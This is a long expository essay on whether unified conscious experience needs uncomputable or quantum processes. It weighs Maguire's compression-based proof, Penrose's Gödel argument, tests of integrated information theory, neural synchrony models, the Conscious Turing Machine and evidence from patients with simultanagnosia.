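The exclusion rule may seem to be an exception because the maximum of integrated information has to be found before there is a fact about who is conscious. Aaronson joked that nature would have to solve an NP-hard problem to decide whether a system is conscious. Someone could try to exploit this by rewiring her brain so that she became unconscious if and only if a certain puzzle had a solution. But she could not tell anyone the answer or remember it afterwards.

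The trick also fails for a more general reason. φ is defined by the probabilities that the system will move from one state to another, and those probabilities already determine everything the system does. The result of the search for a maximum has no further effect on the system, so no instrument could measure it directly. In a soap film, by contrast, the forces that shorten the film also produce a visible network.

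Φ is also computable for any system with finitely many units and states, since a machine could try every way of dividing the system. Maguire and colleagues conclude otherwise only because they redefine integration. *Integrated information theory* (2026) stresses that the procedure for calculating Φ is a tool for researchers and that IIT doesn't regard consciousness as an algorithm. So a proponent of IIT can deny that experience is computation even though every number in the theory is computable.

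### Tests on human brains

Since nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, experimenters test simpler predictions that IIT's supporters derive from it. The Cogitate consortium, which includes supporters of IIT and of the rival global neuronal workspace theory, ran the largest test so far. Workspace theory holds that a content becomes conscious when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Both sides agreed in advance on which results would count for or against each theory. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan.

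Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the study had 256 participants and used magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic recordings from outside the head and electrodes inside it. IIT's supporters expected activity at the back of the cortex to last as long as a person saw an image, and it did in some visual areas. They also expected areas at the back of the cortex to stay synchronised for that time, but the researchers did not find lasting synchrony.

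That failure matters for binding because synchrony was meant to be a sign that separate areas were forming one whole. The lasting activity is a less distinctive sign, since an area that merely processes the image might also stay active while the image is there. But synchrony is an indirect measure of φ. Two areas that don't affect each other can fire in step because a third drives both, and areas need not fire in step even if they strongly affect each other. The result weakens IIT's account of the brain more than it weakens the definition of φ.

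The rival theory did no better. Its supporters expected the front of the brain to respond again when the image disappeared, but the places that had responded strongly when it appeared generally didn't. The consortium did not declare a winner. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

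## The view that unified experience is not computable

*Is Consciousness Computable?* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2014) offers a proof that no program can merge information as thoroughly as a unified mind would have to. If the proof is correct, quantum computers can't achieve binding either, since a Turing machine can simulate them. This is a stronger claim than those of Pearce, Gómez-Emilsson and the supporters of integrated information theory, who can all accept that a Turing machine could calculate whatever a brain does. Roger Penrose also concludes that the mind does something uncomputable, but he argues from mathematical understanding rather than binding.

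### The shortest description of a string

The proof relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. A million repetitions of "10" have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. In *A Gentle Introduction to the Algorithmic Agent and Kolmogorov Theory*, Ruffini gives the less obvious example of π, whose first billion digits look like noise but can be produced by a short, simple program.

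Most strings have no such description. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits but only 2^*n* − 1 shorter programs, so at least one string can't be compressed. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

No program can work out the complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

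The proof also needs *conditional* complexity, written C(*y*|*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints *y* given *x* as input. If *x* and *y* are long strings that differ only in their first bit, C(*y*|*x*) is tiny. Changing the programming language changes all these lengths by at most a fixed number of bits.

### Why the merging must lose nothing

Maguire and colleagues begin with an example adapted from Tononi, in which a candle factory has an electronic nose that recognises a million smells, far more than a person can. Its response to chocolate would be the same if someone deleted the other 999,999 entries from its database, so it is equivalent to a million separate detectors. A technician could also erase the record of one smell and leave the rest intact. But when a person smells chocolate, the effect spreads through their memories, and a surgeon would struggle to remove it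 without disturbing anything else. They treat this resistance to editing as the mark of integration.

An XOR gate is a standard example of integrated information, because knowing only one input doesn't help you predict the output. But two bits go in and only one comes out, so a brain that merged each new stimulus with its memories in this way would keep destroying the memories. The researchers therefore require *lossless* merging, in which different inputs always give different results.

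Their model of integration is a perfectly compressed file. Damaging one bit of a plain text file spoils one letter, but in a perfectly compressed file every bit depends on the others for its meaning, and no group of bits corresponds to the first word. The most direct translation of Tononi's measure into Kolmogorov's terms didn't capture this, because it gave a high score to writing one string after another. So they defined integration by how hard the combined result is to edit.

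### Two strings merged and edited

Writing the strings 1011 and 1101 side by side gives 10111101. This does not merge them, because flipping the first bit of the result still flips the first bit of the first string.

Read as binary numbers, the strings 1011 and 1101 are 11 and 13, and their product is 143, or 10001111 in binary. If we know that both numbers are prime and that the smaller one comes first, we can recover them from the product, because 143 has no other prime factors. Flipping the first bit of 1011 gives 0011, or 3, and the product becomes 39, or 00100111. Changing that one input bit changes three of the eight output bits.

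Someone who has only the first product can still work out the second by factoring 143, flipping the bit and multiplying again. A few lines of code can do this for primes of any length. So, given the first product, the second has a short description in Kolmogorov's sense.

The formal definition rules this out. Let *m* be a lossless merging function, *z* a pair of strings and *z′* an edited version of the pair. The function is *integrating* if, for all such pairs,

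C(*m*(*z′*)|*m*(*z*)) ≥ C(*m*(*z′*)) − C(*z′*|*z*).

Knowing the old merged state shortens the description of the new one by at most the number of bits needed to describe the edit. The merged states are like entries in an infinite codebook that has a separate entry for every pair of strings, where you can infer almost nothing about the others from any one entry.

### The proof

Maguire and colleagues prove by contradiction that no program computes an integrating function. The lengths below are only for illustration.

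1. Suppose a program computes *m*. Choose an incompressible *z* of a million bits, and let *z′* be the same string with its first bit flipped.
2. A second program receives *m*(*z*) and applies *m* to every possible string until one gives *m*(*z*). That string must be *z*, since *m* is lossless. The program flips the first bit and applies *m* again, which gives *m*(*z′*).
3. The second program is the same for every *z*, so its length doesn't grow with the string. Suppose it is 1,000 bits long.
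4. The complexity of *m*(*z′*) is close to a million bits. If it were much lower, a short program could recover *z* from that description, and *z* would be compressible after all.
5. Describing the edit takes perhaps 50 bits. If *m* were integrating, getting from *m*(*z*) to *m*(*z′*) would therefore take a program of nearly a million bits, but the second program does it with 1,000.

The proof is valid, but it depends on a conflict between the two requirements. If merging loses nothing, the original can be recovered, and anyone who recovers it can easily edit it.

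The theorem also doesn't show whether the editing is practical. The search in step 2 may have to go through 2^1,000,000 strings, and Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of a program, not its running time. If the two primes in the earlier example had several hundred digits each, no known classical method could edit their product in a human lifetime. So a classical computer can already merge two strings in a way that, as far as anyone knows, no classical computer can practically undo.

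### A weaker definition

Complete integration may be too much to expect of a brain, so Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016), in *Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression*, propose a much weaker requirement. They define *edit difficulty* as the number of bits needed to get from one merged state to another, divided by the number needed to describe the second state from scratch, for whichever small edit is easiest. A digital photograph scores close to 0. A score of 1 means that the first state is no help in describing the second. A function counts as integrating if its score stays above some fixed fraction, such as 1 per cent, for every input.

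They prove that no program computes a function of this kind either. A 1,000-bit editing program is less than 1 per cent of the total once the merged state contains more than 100,000 bits of information, and the fraction shrinks as the strings get longer.

This weakens the requirement, but it still concerns strings of unlimited length. An edit counts as small only if its description is no longer than the logarithm of the string's length. An edit that takes 50 bits to describe therefore counts as small only in a string of at least 2^50 bits, or about 10^15. The edit might take fewer bits to describe in a different programming language, but then the result for any particular string depends on the choice of language.

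Perfect compression fails both definitions of integration. Someone who has the shortest program for a string can run it and flip a bit of the output. Given a few extra bits specifying the length of the edited string's shortest program, they can then run all programs of that length in parallel until one prints the edited string. These instructions are short, so the old compressed file makes the new one much shorter to describe. Although perfect compression is uncomputable, it therefore isn't integrating in the sense that the theorem requires. This means the theorem doesn't support the idea that minds are unified because they compress.

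### What a finite brain can do

A finite system with finitely many possible inputs computes a computable function, because a program can contain a table with the right output for every input. Aaronson imagines a table of one person's responses in every possible conversation of up to five minutes. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but a Turing machine could hold it because its tape is unlimited. Because of noise, a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states and receives only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a lifetime, so some program could do whatever the brain does to merge those inputs.

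The theorem is about functions with infinitely many inputs, so this doesn't contradict it, but it does mean that nobody can apply the theorem directly to a person. Suppose a computer stores a random codebook that gives each of the 2^40 strings of 40 bits a different 40-bit code. The codebook takes up about 5.5 terabytes, which fits on a large hard disk. Nobody without the codebook could work out one code from another, but anyone who had it could look them up. If this is enough integration for a unified mind, a classical computer can have it, and if it isn't, a finite brain can't have enough either.

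Maguire and colleagues could reply that their theorem is about the general rule a brain follows, just as complexity theory is about multiplication in general and not a single calculation. However, the school method of multiplication works for numbers of any length. Nobody has found a rule that determines what a brain would do with inputs of any length, so there is no infinite function to call uncomputable.

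They might instead say that brains only approximate a perfect data compressor, which is how they describe all successful predictors, including plants and animals. But a computer can approximate one too. It can keep finding shorter programs for a file, although it can never be sure that it has found the shortest. If an approximation is enough for unity, the theorem is no reason to deny unity to computers.

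The 2016 paper also mentions a contest to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. By 2009, the best program had compressed the text to 15.9 megabytes, while Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of the information in English suggests that a person could compress it to 12. Doing so would be evidence of human skill at finding patterns, but not of an uncomputable ability. If a 12-megabyte version exists, a computer could find it by trying every file of that size, given enough time.

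### Whether brains merge without loss

People forget most of what they see, so different experiences can presumably leave the brain in the same state. If so, the function from experience to memory isn't lossless, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Maguire and colleagues reply that a system has to separate signal from noise before it can select what to forget, and that this separation requires lossless compression. This may be a fair defence of the link between compression and intelligence, but for the theorem to apply, they would also have to show that the brain keeps all of the signal.

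In the 2014 paper, they argue that memory must be almost lossless because it would otherwise decay with each use. Their later paper reports evidence that recall does make memories easier to change. Gräff and colleagues weakened old fear memories in mice with a drug that acted while their brains were storing a recalled memory again. Ramirez and colleagues gave mice a false memory by stimulating particular cells in the hippocampus. The mice then froze in a place where they had never been shocked.

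Maguire and colleagues answer that these edits may not be precise enough. They ask whether someone could make you believe your toothbrush is green instead of blue without affecting anything else you know. This is a sensible question about human memory, but even a clear "no" would not show that memory is uncomputable. Changing one entry in a large database can also require thousands of other changes if many entries depend on it.

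The argument is also more about memory than phenomenal binding. Whether a surgeon could remove the memory of yesterday's smell of chocolate has little to do with why an apple's redness and roundness belong to one experience now. A person who forgot the apple a minute later would still have seen it as one thing.

### Binding as what observers can't undo

Maguire and colleagues offer a milder reading of their result. They recognise that a brain obeys the laws of physics, so any change that loses no information should be reversible in theory. The irreversibility may then come from the limits of the people trying to take the system apart. In the 2016 paper, they say that binding doesn't happen "in any absolute sense". On their account, we regard a creature as unified when the best way to predict it is to treat it as one agent with beliefs and aims, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the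 "intentional stance".

On this reading, binding no longer requires anything uncomputable. A process can run on a classical computer and still be impossible to undo in practice, as with multiplying large primes. A large neural network that nobody could take apart would also count as unified. As an opposite case, the researchers describe a chatbot that people stop thinking of as conscious once they learn that its replies depend only on the previous sentence.

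This is a plausible account of why people attribute minds to things, but a much less convincing account of phenomenal binding, because a headache and the hum of a fridge would still be parts of one experience even if neuroscientists got better at predicting the person who had them. The 2016 paper accepts that consciousness is more than something observers attribute. It suggests that people develop a sense of self by modelling themselves in order to predict others who are modelling them, but a computer can model itself too.

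### Ruffini's computable version

Ruffini (2017), in *An algorithmic information theory of consciousness*, uses the same mathematics but does not claim that consciousness is uncomputable. He takes the existence of consciousness as an axiom and asks what gives experience its structure. He answers that a brain runs short programs that model the world and compares their output with sensory input.

In *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent*, Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek (2025) propose that the structure of an experience reflects the structure of a compressive model, which generates data from a much smaller set of numbers. For example, a picture of a cat may have millions of pixels, but a good model can generate it from far fewer numbers for the cat's shape, position and so on. They define an *algorithmic agent* as an information-processing system that has goals, exchanges information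 with the world, builds and runs compressive models, and plans its actions. Animals, plants and suitably designed AI systems all qualify.

The theory avoids uncomputability because an agent needs a good short model, not the shortest possible one. Ruffini (2024), in *Kolmogorov Theory*, says that agents calculate "effectively computable" functions, though he warns against concluding that a brain is built like a laptop.

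Ruffini's account explains feature binding well. If one model generates an apple's colour, outline and movement together, the features are already assigned to the same object. It is less clear why running the model should produce one subject who experiences them all. Ruffini takes the existence of consciousness as an axiom, so he can explain the structure of experience without answering that question. Still, his theory shows that one can treat compression as central to the mind and hold that everything the mind does is computable.

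### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Penrose's argument starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A *formal system* is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, can't prove its own consistency. Penrose argues that people can nevertheless see that such a system is consistent. He concludes that no program can produce mathematical understanding. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) finds two arguments from Gödel's theorem in Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind*, and considers the second more interesting, though it has been widely ignored.

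If Penrose is right, the mind goes beyond BQP, and Gödel's theorem limits quantum computers just as it limits classical ones. He expects the new physics this requires to come from the way gravity changes quantum mechanics. He told Aaronson that he prefers "gravitized quantum mechanics" to "quantum gravity" because he thinks quantum theory itself has to change.

Penrose's argument does not address binding. A child who knows nothing of formal systems can see a red apple as one thing. Extending Penrose's conclusion to phenomenal binding would require a further argument that joining the apple's colour and shape takes the same uncomputable ability as seeing that a set of axioms is consistent.

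Aaronson also doubts that people have this ability. He is very confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and the standard axioms of set theory seem consistent to him too. But he has no idea whether they remain consistent when someone adds an axiom about rank-into-rank cardinals, an exotic kind of infinity. He relies on trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a program from using the same fallible process. Alan Turing gave much the same reply in his paper on the Turing test. This reply seems decisive unless Penrose can show that human mathematical insight is reliable in a way that no program could be.

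At their 2016 debate, Penrose relied instead on an argument from evolution. He argued that an algorithm for producing mathematical truths would not have helped anyone escape a sabre-toothed tiger, so natural selection must have given people a general capacity for understanding, which Penrose holds is not algorithmic. Aaronson answers that claims about what couldn't have evolved have a poor record in biology. The argument also doesn't show that a general capacity can't be algorithmic. Selection could have favoured a general learning algorithm because it helped people hunt or deal with each other, and they could later have used it for mathematics.

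### Why an uncomputable process would feel like anything

Aaronson's deeper objection is that uncomputable powers, such as solving the halting problem, would not make consciousness any less mysterious. He asks why "a big hardware upgrade" for the brain should help. The same objection applies to the theorem about merging. Suppose an engineer somehow built the infinite codebook and a robot used it to combine the colour and shape of every apple. The robot would compute something no classical computer could, but we would have no more reason to think it saw each apple as one thing.

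Penrose could say that uncomputability is only a sign of the right physics, and that the physics itself produces the experience. Aaronson thinks every sceptic about machine consciousness has a duty to name a physical difference between brains and computers, and he credits Penrose with doing so. But if the new physics produces experience, it has to account for the unity of experience, and knowing that no program could simulate this physics doesn't help explain how it would do that.

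## The view that classical computation is enough

The simplest alternative to these proposals is that neurons achieve binding through their ordinary activity, and that a classical computer with the right organisation could do it too. People who hold this view reject both the claim about power and the claim about realisation. The view has a lot in its favour, since neurons communicate by signals that classical physics describes well, and engineers already know how to make separate processes act as one. Its supporters find it harder to explain why anyone should have a single experience when separate processes act as one.

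### Binding by time, place and broadcast

Suppose separate groups of neurons detect red, green, round and pear-shaped. When an apple and a pear are both in view, all four groups fire, and a list of the active groups doesn't reveal which colour goes with which shape. A timing code would solve this. The groups for red and round could fire together every 25 milliseconds, and the groups for green and pear-shaped could fire together halfway between. A cell that responds only to simultaneous inputs could then respond to red with round but not to red with pear-shaped. Peter Milner and Christoph von der Malsburg proposed versions of this idea in 1974 and 1981. Cells in the visual cortex tend to fire at the same time when they respond to related features.

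Attention to locations could also combine features. In Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade's feature integration theory, the brain registers colours and shapes separately, and attending to one place picks out the features there. This would explain why people combine features wrongly when they have too little time to attend to each item.

In *Phenomenal Experience and the Perceptual Binding State*, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2019) points out that the two theories predict similar observations. He compares neurons to computers on the internet, which exchange short messages to join a group, stay in it or leave it. If many groups of neurons exchanged messages like these, researchers would see synchronised oscillations. Synchrony might therefore be a result of binding rather than its cause.

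Binding a whole scene requires a broader mechanism. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a *global workspace*, which he compared to a theatre. Many specialised processes form the audience. They compete to put content on a small stage, and all of them receive whatever appears there. If "red apple rolling left" reaches the stage, the processes that control speech, reaching and memory all receive the same content and can act on it consistently.

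A programmer can reproduce each of these mechanisms with a time stamp, a location or a shared message.

### Firing together at a distance

Nerve impulses can take tens of milliseconds to travel between distant parts of the cortex, yet recordings have found distant areas firing with no lag, even in opposite hemispheres. This need not mean that something faster than a nerve impulse connects them, because two events can coincide without a signal passing between them at that moment. For example, people in two cities can start work at exactly nine because they set their clocks beforehand.

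Vicente, Gollo and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamical relaying can yield zero time lag neuronal synchrony*, showed how neurons might fire in synchrony despite the delay in signals between them. They simulated three neurons in a row, with connections running both ways between neighbours and a delay of 8 milliseconds on each connection. On its own, each neuron fired every 14.7 milliseconds, and the three started out of step. After the neurons had exchanged only a few spikes, the two outer ones were firing at the same time.

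This works because the middle neuron acts as a relay. Its spikes take 8 milliseconds to reach each outer neuron, so they arrive at both at once. An incoming spike changes when a neuron next fires, by an amount that depends on how far the neuron is through its cycle. If one outer neuron is ahead of the other, the same spike shifts them by different amounts, and these shifts add up until the two fire together. From then on, they receive the same input at the same point in their cycles, so they stay synchronized.

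The outer neurons synchronised at 28 of the 30 delays the researchers tried, from 1 to 30 milliseconds. At 3 and 10 milliseconds, they fired chaotically. Two neurons connected directly, without a relay, failed to synchronise over large ranges of delays. The relay also worked for three populations of 4,175 neurons each, with background noise. When the researchers connected the outer populations directly instead, the zero-lag synchrony disappeared.

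Signals from the relay have to take about the same time to reach both ends. If the delay is 8 milliseconds on one side and 11 on the other, the outer neurons fire about 3 milliseconds apart. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, may be well placed for this because its signals take about the same time to reach almost any part of the cortex. But each half of the thalamus connects almost entirely to its own hemisphere, so synchrony between the hemispheres probably depends on the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins them. Cutting it in cats disrupted that synchrony, as one would expect if ordinary nerve signals synchronise the hemispheres.

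Vicente and colleagues present the model as a proof of principle, not a copy of any particular circuit. In *Mechanisms of Zero-Lag Synchronization in Cortical Motifs* (2014), Gollo, Mirasso and colleagues report that relaying copes better with noise and mismatched neurons than the other proposed mechanisms, and that a shared driver, which many researchers had expected to work, was unreliable. In *When Long-Range Zero-Lag Synchronization is Feasible in Cortical Networks* (2012), Viriyopase, Bojak and colleagues note that some recordings do show a lag, so the brain may need perfect synchrony less often than people think.

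Zero-lag synchrony is therefore no reason to look for non-classical signals. It also does not reliably indicate conscious experience, because neurons fire in synchrony under anaesthesia too.

### The Conscious Turing Machine

In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024), Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum turn Baars's theatre into a precise design called the Conscious Turing Machine. Its audience is 2^24 (about 17 million) processors, a number they chose because the human cortex has roughly 10 million columns of cells. Each processor is an ordinary computer with its own memory. The stage holds a single "chunk" of information, which contains a short message, a record of where and when the chunk originated, and a positive or negative value. The size of the value indicates how important or urgent the message is.

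At every tick of a clock, all the processors enter chunks in a knockout tournament. Chunks compete in pairs, and after 24 rounds one chunk reaches the stage. Each match is a weighted coin toss. In the simplest version, a chunk's chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined weight, and the winner carries the combined weight forward.

Suppose there are only four chunks, with weights of 6 and 2 in one match and 1 and 3 in the other:

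- The chunk with weight 6 wins its first match with probability 6/8 and goes through with a weight of 8.
- The winner of the other match goes through with a weight of 4.
- The first chunk then wins the final with probability 8/12, so its overall chance is 6/8 × 8/12 = 6/12.

That is exactly its share of the total weight. The 8s cancel in the same way wherever the chunk starts, so a processor's position in the tournament doesn't affect its chunk's chance of winning. Blum and Blum included chance in the tournament because, without it, a chunk with a value of 1,024 would never reach the stage while another had 1,025.

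Selecting a chunk for the single slot takes time. According to *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), an earlier account of the model, the tournament takes one tick per round and the broadcast takes one more. At ten ticks a second, a chunk needs 2.4 seconds to reach the stage. If eight chunks met in each match instead of two, this would fall to 0.8 seconds, which Blum and Blum consider closer to what happens in a brain. A new tournament starts at every tick, so the stage still receives ten chunks a second.

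Doubling the number of processors doubles the number of matches but adds only one round. Linking every processor to every other would take about 2^48 links, or 280 trillion, whereas the tournament and the broadcast need only about 50 million. This is a good answer to Gómez-Emilsson's worry about crossing wires, because a system can share a message among all its parts without a wire between every pair. Processors can also form direct links after their chunks reach the stage in succession. The Blums use these links to explain why riding a bicycle eventually needs little conscious attention.

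The design needs only modest classical resources. The Blums say that its feeling of consciousness comes from how it works inside, not from its computing power or outward behaviour. They add that a simulation that changed the design's key internal structures would not, in general, have the same experiences.

The Blums conclude that machine consciousness is inevitable, because engineers could clearly build their machine and because its design agrees in outline with the main scientific theories of consciousness. The second reason is weak, because those theories disagree about what is sufficient for consciousness, and agreeing with each of them in outline doesn't establish that the machine would be conscious. For example, the Blums say that the machine's feedback and connections contribute to a high Φ, but they don't calculate it. According to integrated information theory, whether the machine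 was conscious would depend on how engineers wired it.

### What the broadcast leaves out

The design explains feature binding well, because the machine can put several features into one message. A message has up to eight "words", each of which points to an earlier broadcast, so one message about a rose can include its colour and its smell.

Blum and Blum introduce phenomenal binding through two axioms. The first is that a broadcast evokes a unitary experience when all the processors receive it simultaneously. The second is that when the processors look up the words in a message, the lookup evokes an experience that fuses the experiences belonging to those words. They then prove that the machine has unitary subjective experiences, but the proof does little more than combine the axioms. Someone who doubts that a classical machine could have a bound experience will doubt the axioms for the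 same reason.

In James's example, twelve men each know one word of a sentence. Broadcasting would be like reading the whole sentence to all twelve, who could then work together on a reply. Each man would then know the sentence, but a further mind made up of all twelve would still be missing.

The Blums could answer that their processors, unlike the men, are unconscious, so only the machine as a whole could have the experience. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't explain why the machine has an experience at all. The boundary is also unclear. If one processor in 17 million received the message a tick late, the first axiom would no longer apply, but it is hard to believe the experience would vanish.

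But everyone in this debate needs a principle that links physics to experience. Pearce identifies an experience with a coherent quantum state, and supporters of integrated information theory identify it with a cause–effect structure. Relying on an axiom is therefore not a particular weakness of the Blums' view. Their axiom also has the advantage of tying unity to something that affects what the system does.

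### Two computational accounts from 2025

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Dissolving the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, say much less about what happens inside an agent. They treat it as a black box with a body, which reads its sensors once per cycle and produces actions. It has "moods", internal signals that depend on its present circumstances and its history, and it uses a learned model of the world to anticipate what comes next. In their view, such an agent is conscious if it can perceive the qualities of events around it and respond to its subjective experience of them. Their account allows for quantum processes inside the box but doesn't require them.

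They compare consciousness to the properties of a running program's behaviour. They argue that any difference in such properties leads to a noticeable difference in what an agent does. It follows that there can't be a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience.

If Wiedermann and van Leeuwen are right, the claim about realisation is false for any classical machine that fully matches a person's behaviour. But their conclusion depends on treating consciousness as a property of behaviour, which their opponents deny. The Blums would probably object too, because they think the internal workings matter. The unfolded network that behaves exactly like a brain with loops would be conscious according to Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, but the Blums' theory doesn't guarantee this. So "classical computation is enough" can mean either that the right behaviour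 is enough or that a classical machine also needs the right internal design.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025) suggest in *Consciousness, natural and artificial* that consciousness is an internal switch that marks input as real or imagined, which gives an animal a sense of "here and now". When people imagine something, they use some of the same brain areas as when they see it, and those areas can trigger fear or flight before any reasoning takes place. Without the switch, an animal that imagined a tiger while planning might run away as if the tiger were real.

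They assume that past experience changes perception, that perception can trigger automatic responses, and that the system represents itself. They think an artificial system could meet these conditions and be conscious, but would gain nothing from it. Engineers could build an equally intelligent machine without automatic responses that imagination might set off, so it wouldn't need the switch. This contradicts the claim about power.

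The switch may well be useful, but it doesn't explain unity. Marking the red and the roundness as real doesn't put them in the same experience. People can also look at a real table while imagining an apple on it, so a single switch would have to alternate quickly between the two, and something else would have to combine the results. Many robots already have software that distinguishes simulated from real input, but few people would take this as a sign of consciousness, even in a robot that also had a model of itself.

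### Unity as joint access

The most direct way to fill the gap is to say that unity is a functional fact. The red and the roundness belong to one experience because the person can report and reason about them together and act on both. A workspace provides these abilities, and on this view nothing further needs explaining.

Wiese (2017) notes that philosophers usually describe phenomenal unity loosely, as "experiencing things together", and often then analyse it as a single conscious state. He argues that other conceptions of unity avoid some of the resulting problems. If unity is a relation between contents, many separate neurons can support it, just as many players can support one game of football. An experience would then not need a single physical thing behind it.

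Bayne and Chalmers's reading of Sperling's experiment is the main evidence against this. Viewers seemed to see all twelve letters together, though they could report only a few. A defender could reply that the viewers had joint access only to something vaguer, such as "three rows of letters", and that the tone determined which row they then identified. That reply is plausible, but the viewers still saw at least a few letters together, and it doesn't explain why access to several letters comes with one experience of them all.

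A functionalist will answer that asking why unity comes with joint access is like asking why water comes with H₂O, since they are the same thing. This answer is consistent, and Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one separately supports functionalism. But access comes in degrees and extends to groups. A company with a noticeboard makes the same message available to all its employees, so if joint access is enough for unity, the company has some unity. To avoid this conclusion, the functionalist has to say which further functions a mind needs.

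### Unity as something the brain represents

Bach answers that the unity belongs to the world the brain models. A novelist can write that a woman saw the whole garden at once, though the words are spread across a page and took an hour to write. Similarly, a brain can represent a unified scene without being physically unified.

Bach supports this with facts about timing. When someone takes a step, the feeling of the foot touching the ground and the sound of the footstep take different times to process, but the person experiences them as one event. A later stimulus can even change the experience of an earlier one. So the brain must put the moment together afterwards. This is a strong reply to the anonymous essay in the Foundational Questions Institute's 2025 contest, which objected that separate neurons can't pool their information in an instant. If the experienced instant is part of the model,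 the neurons don't have to pool their information instantly.

In Bach's theory, the model consists of many variables and the relationships that currently connect them, which he calls the "binding state". Phenomenal consciousness is the memory of such a state. The subject is also part of the model, a character that the brain uses to predict and control the organism. He concludes that only a simulation can be conscious, not a physical system, which reverses the usual objection to conscious computers. Closer to Truth's *Bach's Cortical Conductor Theory* also reports his claim that people without the brain's attention system would be "sleepwalkers" who could still coordinate perception and movement.

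An obvious objection is that representing unity is different from having it. The woman in the novel doesn't see anything, and her garden is unified only for a reader. Bach accepts that a coherent binding state is probably not sufficient for experience, and he asks what would be listening if the brain broadcast a kind of radio programme. He answers that the experience is itself a model of what the system is attending to, and that the organism uses this model to regulate its behaviour. But then the model counts as an experience because of how the organism uses it, which is again a functional account.

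Bach's reliance on memory causes a further problem. He says people have experienced something if and only if they can recall having attended to it. On this view, a person who looked at an apple and immediately lost all memory of it never experienced it. It seems more likely that she did experience it and then forgot.

### Less unity than there seems to be

Daniel Dennett would say there is less to explain than people think. Blum and Blum compare their tournament to his "multiple drafts", in which the brain produces many versions of events at once and they compete for "fame in the brain". On this view, there doesn't have to be a single place or moment where everything comes together. Blum and Blum also cite his description of consciousness as a "user illusion", an interface that hides what goes on behind it. They compare consciousness to a film, which feels continuous but is made of still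 pictures.

The classical view is more plausible if people experience only a few items at a time and mistakenly believe that the rest of the scene is there in full detail. The brain would then only have to supply details when someone looks for them, rather than hold a rich, seamless field together.

But a film feels continuous to a viewer, and the comparison with film doesn't explain what unifies the viewer's experience. Even if introspection greatly exaggerates how unified experience is, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson's example of seeing two words together still needs explaining. The same reply applies to joint access and Bach's model, because seeing two words together seems to involve more than being able to report both or the brain representing them as a pair.

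Dennett's best response is to ask how anyone knows this. A classical process could produce a person's judgement that she sees both words at once, just as it produces a judgement about the weather. If it does, she would be just as sure of the unity whether or not her neurons were entangled or her brain's electromagnetic field had a closed pocket. Pearce would say that she is directly aware of the unity and doesn't have to infer it. That may be true, but her report of it still has causes in the brain, and nobody has shown that a classical machine couldn't reproduce any of them.

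## Whether binding makes any task easier

If bound experience gives people computing power, people who lose some of that binding should get worse at certain tasks, and machines without bound experience should be bad at the same tasks. Gómez-Emilsson has cited people with disorders of perception as evidence of such losses, and Pearce predicted in 2010 that classical robots would fail at such tasks.

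### What patients lose

People with *simultanagnosia* can see only one object at a time, although their eyes work. Shown an apple and a pear, they may notice only the apple. In Qualia Computing's *Phenomenal Binding is incompatible with the Computational Theory of Mind*, Gómez-Emilsson argues from this condition, schizophrenia and high doses of ketamine that phenomenal binding is useful, because people process information less well when it breaks down. He suggests that natural selection may have recruited consciousness for this reason.

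But these conditions can also disrupt feature binding. Someone who can't take in two objects at once can't easily compare them, but a robot that could track only one object would have the same difficulty, whether or not it experienced anything. Ketamine also impairs memory and attention. To show that phenomenal binding itself is useful, we would need a patient whose brain still assigned every feature to the right object and made full use of the results, but who did worse because they no longer experienced the features together.

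Motion blindness is weaker evidence still. The patients Revonsuo describes no longer see movement, but they still see each object's colour and shape as belonging together. Any trouble they have pouring a drink or crossing a road shows how useful it is to perceive movement.

Coslett and Lie (2008), in *Simultanagnosia*, report that K.E., a man with damage to both parietal lobes, could name only one attribute of an object. For example, he could read a word aloud but not name the colour of its ink. Yet attributes that he couldn't report still influenced his performance. In other tests, he was more likely to report both of two items if their meanings were related, so his brain had apparently processed the meaning of items that he often failed to report. When the two items were the same thing, he reported both on only 2 to 4 per cent of trials.

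Much of K.E.'s visual processing therefore continued without reportable experience. This doesn't show that his brain still bound the colour to the word, since each card had only one word on it and the colour couldn't belong to anything else. But Coslett and Lie's explanation doesn't support Gómez-Emilsson's argument. They suggest that the brain has a limited capacity for binding an object's identity to its location, and that a person becomes aware of the object only if this binding succeeds. On that account, K.E. lost the experience because he lost feature binding.

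Another patient, R.M., had damage where the parietal and occipital lobes meet. When he watched two letters moving in different ways, he often reported the shape of one with the motion of the other. Even when he got two features of a letter right, he could get the third wrong. This looks like a failure to assign features to the right letter, which could also happen in a camera system with a faulty tracking program.

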